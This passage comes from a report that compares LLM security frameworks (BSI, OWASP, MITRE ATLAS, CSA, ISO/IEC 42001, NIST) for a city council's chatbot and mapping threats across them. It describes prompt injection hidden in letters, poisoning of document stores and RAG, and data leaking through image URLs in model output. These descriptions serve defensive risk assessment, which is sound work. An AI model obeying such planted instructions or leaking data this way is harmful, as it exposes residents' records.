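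With the poisoned office guidance, for instance, the false income limit enters through the document store and appears in a reply to a tenant. The city can reduce the risk at the store, before a clerk has to spot a wrong figure in a draft. The division of controls also helps the city work out what to ask the supplier. SAIF has no scale for likelihood or damage, so the city would still need its matrix.

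### The Cloud Security Alliance and ISO/IEC 42001

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is most useful when a team designs access rights. Besides keeping authorisation outside the LLM, it wants ordinary software to check identities and to deny access by default, as Campus Technology reports. It covers several common designs, including document search, LLMs that write and run code, and agents. For each plugin, the alliance suggests asking:

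- Does it need full network access?
- Which files does it need?
- Does it need to write, or is reading enough?
- If the connected system allows only broad permissions, can the plugin itself restrict them?

The last question matters for old software. If the council's archive has a single permission for "all files", the council can route requests through a small program that returns one case at a time.

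The Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection-Resilient LLMs* (2026) adds checks that depend on context, such as a new device or location, and recommends separate identities for parts of the application. At the city, the software that fills the vector database would have a different account from the software that searches it. The alliance expects this design to turn prompt injection into "a nuisance instead of a breach". That seems right for stolen credentials and stray requests, but too optimistic for a malicious letter in an officer's normal session, where the device, location and rights all look correct.

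The alliance also publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which comes with a questionnaire for suppliers. The first version, from July 2025, had 243 control objectives. A small organisation can take questions from the questionnaire without trying to implement all the objectives.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to set risk criteria, assess risks, consider the effects on individuals and society, choose controls and have management approve the remaining risk. It also requires internal audits and regular reviews. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

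The certificate covers the supplier's management system, not the security of a particular chatbot. A certified supplier could still sell an assistant that reads email from unknown senders and can send data to any address. The city should ask which products and departments the certificate covers and, whatever the answer, ask for the test results.

### NIST's frameworks

NIST is a government body, but many private companies also use its texts. Its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the application and its context, "measure" covers the assessment of risks, and "manage" covers the response to them. The framework deals with discrimination and other social harms as well as security.

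NIST added a generative AI profile to its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2024. The profile describes twelve risks, including invented answers and threats to privacy and information security, and suggests more than 200 actions. Unlike BSI-Standard 200-3, neither the framework nor the profile includes a ready-made risk matrix.

NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions from the AI RMF's accompanying playbook as they find relevant. This makes the framework easy to adopt, but it also means that the claim "We follow NIST" gives almost no information about what a supplier has done. A supplier that makes this claim should be able to name the actions it took.

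NIST's more specific security texts are at an earlier stage. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft, published on 16 December 2025, that applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. One of its three parts concerns organisations that integrate an AI system, for example in customer service, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues) summarises the discussion of the draft in January 2026. According to NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), comments will feed into an initial public draft. A team can therefore borrow ideas from the preliminary draft but shouldn't make it a contractual requirement.

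The control overlays would help more with choosing safeguards. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls adapted from a general baseline. An American authority could then start from a list already adapted to LLM assistants. NIST had hoped to publish the first draft for comment in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. A year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* offered only the original concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. The overlays for LLM assistants, single agents and groups of agents were still proposals. The main change in October 2026 was the project's name, which now uses the government's new term "super intelligence".

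On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks that focuses on agents, with comments due by 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These categories overlap with the BSI's six properties of evasion attacks. The draft helps a team describe a threat precisely but leaves the team to rate it.

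### Which step each one supports

The following table rates how much each set of documents helps with each step. "Detailed" means the documents contain a procedure or enough specific material to work from. "Partial" means they contain general requirements or examples. "Little" means a team will need another source.

| Step | BSI and ANSSI | OWASP lists | ATLAS | SAIF | CSA | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI RMF and profile |
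|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the application | Detailed | Little | Little | Partial | Partial | Partial | Detailed |
| List threats | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Rate them | Detailed | Partial | Little | Little | Little | Partial | Partial |
| Choose safeguards | Detailed | Detailed | Partial | Partial | Detailed | Partial | Partial |
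| Test | Partial | Partial | Detailed | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Accept the remaining risk | Detailed | Little | Little | Little | Little | Detailed | Partial |
| Operate and review | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Detailed | Partial |

The BSI and ANSSI column combines several documents, so it looks better than any one of them would alone. The BSI's catalogue has no rating method, BSI-Standard 200-3 lists no LLM threats, and much of the help with describing the application comes from ANSSI. A team therefore has to combine agency documents, just as it has to combine industry frameworks.

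The industry material offers the least guidance on rating and accepting risks. This isn't surprising, since people who have never seen the council's files can describe an attack on them but can't decide how much harm the council should tolerate.

### The same threats under different names

A team that uses several threat lists needs to know which entries overlap. Three of the council's risks correspond roughly as follows:

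| Threat at the council | BSI catalogue, version 2.0 | OWASP list, 2026 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter contains a hidden instruction | R28, indirect prompt injection | LLM01, prompt injection | The indirect form of LLM prompt injection |
| Someone changes a planning policy | R18, knowledge poisoning | LLM05, data and model poisoning, and LLM09, vector and embedding weaknesses | RAG poisoning |
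| The chatbot invents a deadline | R4, poor output quality | LLM07, misinformation | No direct equivalent, because there is no attacker |

The entries differ in scope. OWASP puts direct and indirect prompt injection in one entry, LLM01, while the BSI uses R26 for a resident who types instructions and R28 for a sentence hidden in a letter. If the council translated LLM01 as R28 alone, its analysis would miss the instructions a resident types. ATLAS covers invented answers when an attacker exploits them, for example by publishing a malicious software package under a name that a model made up.

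OWASP and the BSI also differ on what counts as a risk. OWASP ranks excessive agency third on its list, while the BSI addresses it through a countermeasure (M17). A team that compared only the lists of risks might wrongly conclude that the BSI catalogue does not cover it.

OWASP's entry on improper output handling fills a gap in the BSI's list of risks. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes improper output handling as model output that reaches another program without validation, which may then run it as a command. Invicti adds that the 2026 entry includes programs that automatically fetch external resources. The entry therefore covers images that leak data through their web addresses. It also covers browsers that run code from a model's answer, which the BSI does not list as a separate risk.

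OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS, the AI RMF and the alliance's control matrix. Invicti's list of the nine includes neither the BSI's catalogue nor ISO/IEC 42001. A German authority will therefore have to map the OWASP risks to the BSI's catalogue itself and update the mapping whenever OWASP or the BSI renumbers its entries.

### Differences that affect a decision

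The BSI asks an organisation to assess its own application, whereas OWASP publishes one ranking of risks for everyone. The council rated invented deadlines, a form of misinformation, as its highest risk, while OWASP ranks misinformation seventh. OWASP's ranking is a sensible starting point for someone with no information about an application, but the council should follow its own inventory where the two differ.

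Agencies mostly give advice, and a company can't prove to a customer that it has followed advice. Certification solves part of this problem. It is available for some government frameworks, such as the BSI's IT-Grundschutz, which has long offered it, but not for every industry framework, including the OWASP Top 10. Certification also encourages organisations to produce the documents an auditor will ask for, whether or not they change anything in the application.

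Agencies are generally more willing than industry frameworks to say that an organisation shouldn't use an LLM. The NCSC says so for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk, and ANSSI rules out automatic critical actions. OWASP advises building a safe system around a model that people can fool, and so assumes that the system will be built. NIST is an exception among the widely used frameworks, since its AI RMF calls for development and deployment to stop while a system poses an unacceptable risk. The Cloud Security Alliance takes a middle position and asks organisations to consider how critical a process is before they rely on an LLM for it.

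The frameworks are also updated at different speeds. MITRE can add a technique to ATLAS soon after researchers demonstrate it, and OWASP has published three editions of its LLM list since 2023. The BSI's catalogue dates from January 2025, and a full revision of an ISO standard usually takes years. Slow revision is less of a problem for a management process than for a list of attacks, because the requirement that management approve the remaining risk will still make sense after a new jailbreak appears, while advice on a particular filter may not.

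Commercial interests are most visible at OWASP. Security vendors F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo began sponsoring its GenAI project in 2026. Steve Wilson, who led the LLM list with Rock Lambros, is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, so Constantin advises reading his column about the list with both roles in mind. The project also runs a directory of AI security products.

These ties don't make the list unreliable, because its main advice is to remove tools and permissions, which an organisation can often do without buying anything. Wilson's suggestions include read-only tools and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. A team should be more careful when the same companies recommend monitoring software or filters, and ask whether changing a setting in the existing application would work as well. Google also has an interest in customers trusting its AI services,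 and firms that audit against ISO/IEC 42001 earn money from certification.

Security agencies don't sell products, but they have incentives too. People are more likely to blame an agency for failing to warn about an attack than for the hours a council could have saved with a chatbot. That may be part of why the five-country guide measures risks in detail but doesn't measure benefits.

### Agreement without independent evidence

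The BSI, the NCSC, OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance all assume that some prompt injections will succeed. These organisations read one another's work and often the same experiments, so their agreement does not amount to four separate confirmations. By 2024 the BSI was already citing OWASP and NIST. The NCSC aligned its four steps with the ETSI standard, which grew out of the UK code. John Sotiropoulos, who wrote the guide to that code, has also helped lead OWASP's work on agents.

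The American texts are just as connected to existing frameworks and guidance. Seven of the nine people who wrote the preliminary Cyber AI Profile worked for MITRE, which maintains ATLAS. NIST intends to base its overlays partly on its own earlier attack taxonomy. According to Executive Gov, the October 2026 practices for agent incidents draw on NIST's general incident-handling guidance.

Shared authors and citations keep terms consistent and save each agency from starting again, but they also mean that a mistake or an omission can spread. If the BSI and OWASP both rely on the same early study, the council learns no more from finding the result in both places than from reading the study once.

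Independent evidence has to come from other sources, such as different research groups testing different applications. The attacks on Bing Chat, the public contest with the simulated e-mail assistant and the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot support the shared assumption much better than a count of documents does. OWASP's incident data are also partly independent of its voters, as their disagreement about misinformation shows. Both the incident data and the vote supported moving excessive agency up to third place, so that change has better support than it would from the vote alone.

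Wilson told ReversingLabs that three years earlier prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, something developers could largely avoid with enough care. He now rejects the comparison, as does the NCSC's David C. They may agree because specialists discuss the problem with one another, but their view also follows from how an LLM processes text, which readers can check for themselves.

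### Choosing a combination

A small firm should choose one short procedure and one threat list. For example, a web shop with twelve employees that buys a support chatbot could follow Singapore's procedure and use OWASP's LLM list to look for threats. The alliance's rule on authorisation would keep the chatbot from deciding who gets a refund. If the chatbot only answers questions about delivery times, the analysis might take two days. The firm can skip ISO/IEC 42001 unless a customer asks for it, because a management system for one chatbot would cost far more than the risk justifies.

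A public authority has more reason to start with agency guidance, because it may have to explain its decision to residents, auditors or a court, and the people it could harm often can't choose another provider. A German council could use BSI-Standard 200-3 for the ratings and the BSI's catalogue as its main threat list. It should add OWASP's entry on output handling and, for an agent, OWASP's agent list. The red team could then use ATLAS to plan its attacks. A French authority could do the same with EBIOS Risk Manager, and an American one with the AI RMF, though each would need to set its own damage classes.

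A software vendor needs more of the industry material because it has to answer questions from many customers. It could check each release against both OWASP lists, build tests from ATLAS and use the alliance's questionnaire to prepare its answers. ISO/IEC 42001 may be worth the cost if large customers require a certificate.

The vendor should also read the agencies' advice as a guide to what public customers will ask. To fill in its own inventory and ratings, a customer such as the council needs to know the product's sources, tools and access rights, and how well it resisted repeated attacks. If the vendor sends only a certificate, the council will have to assume that the product can do anything the vendor hasn't ruled out.
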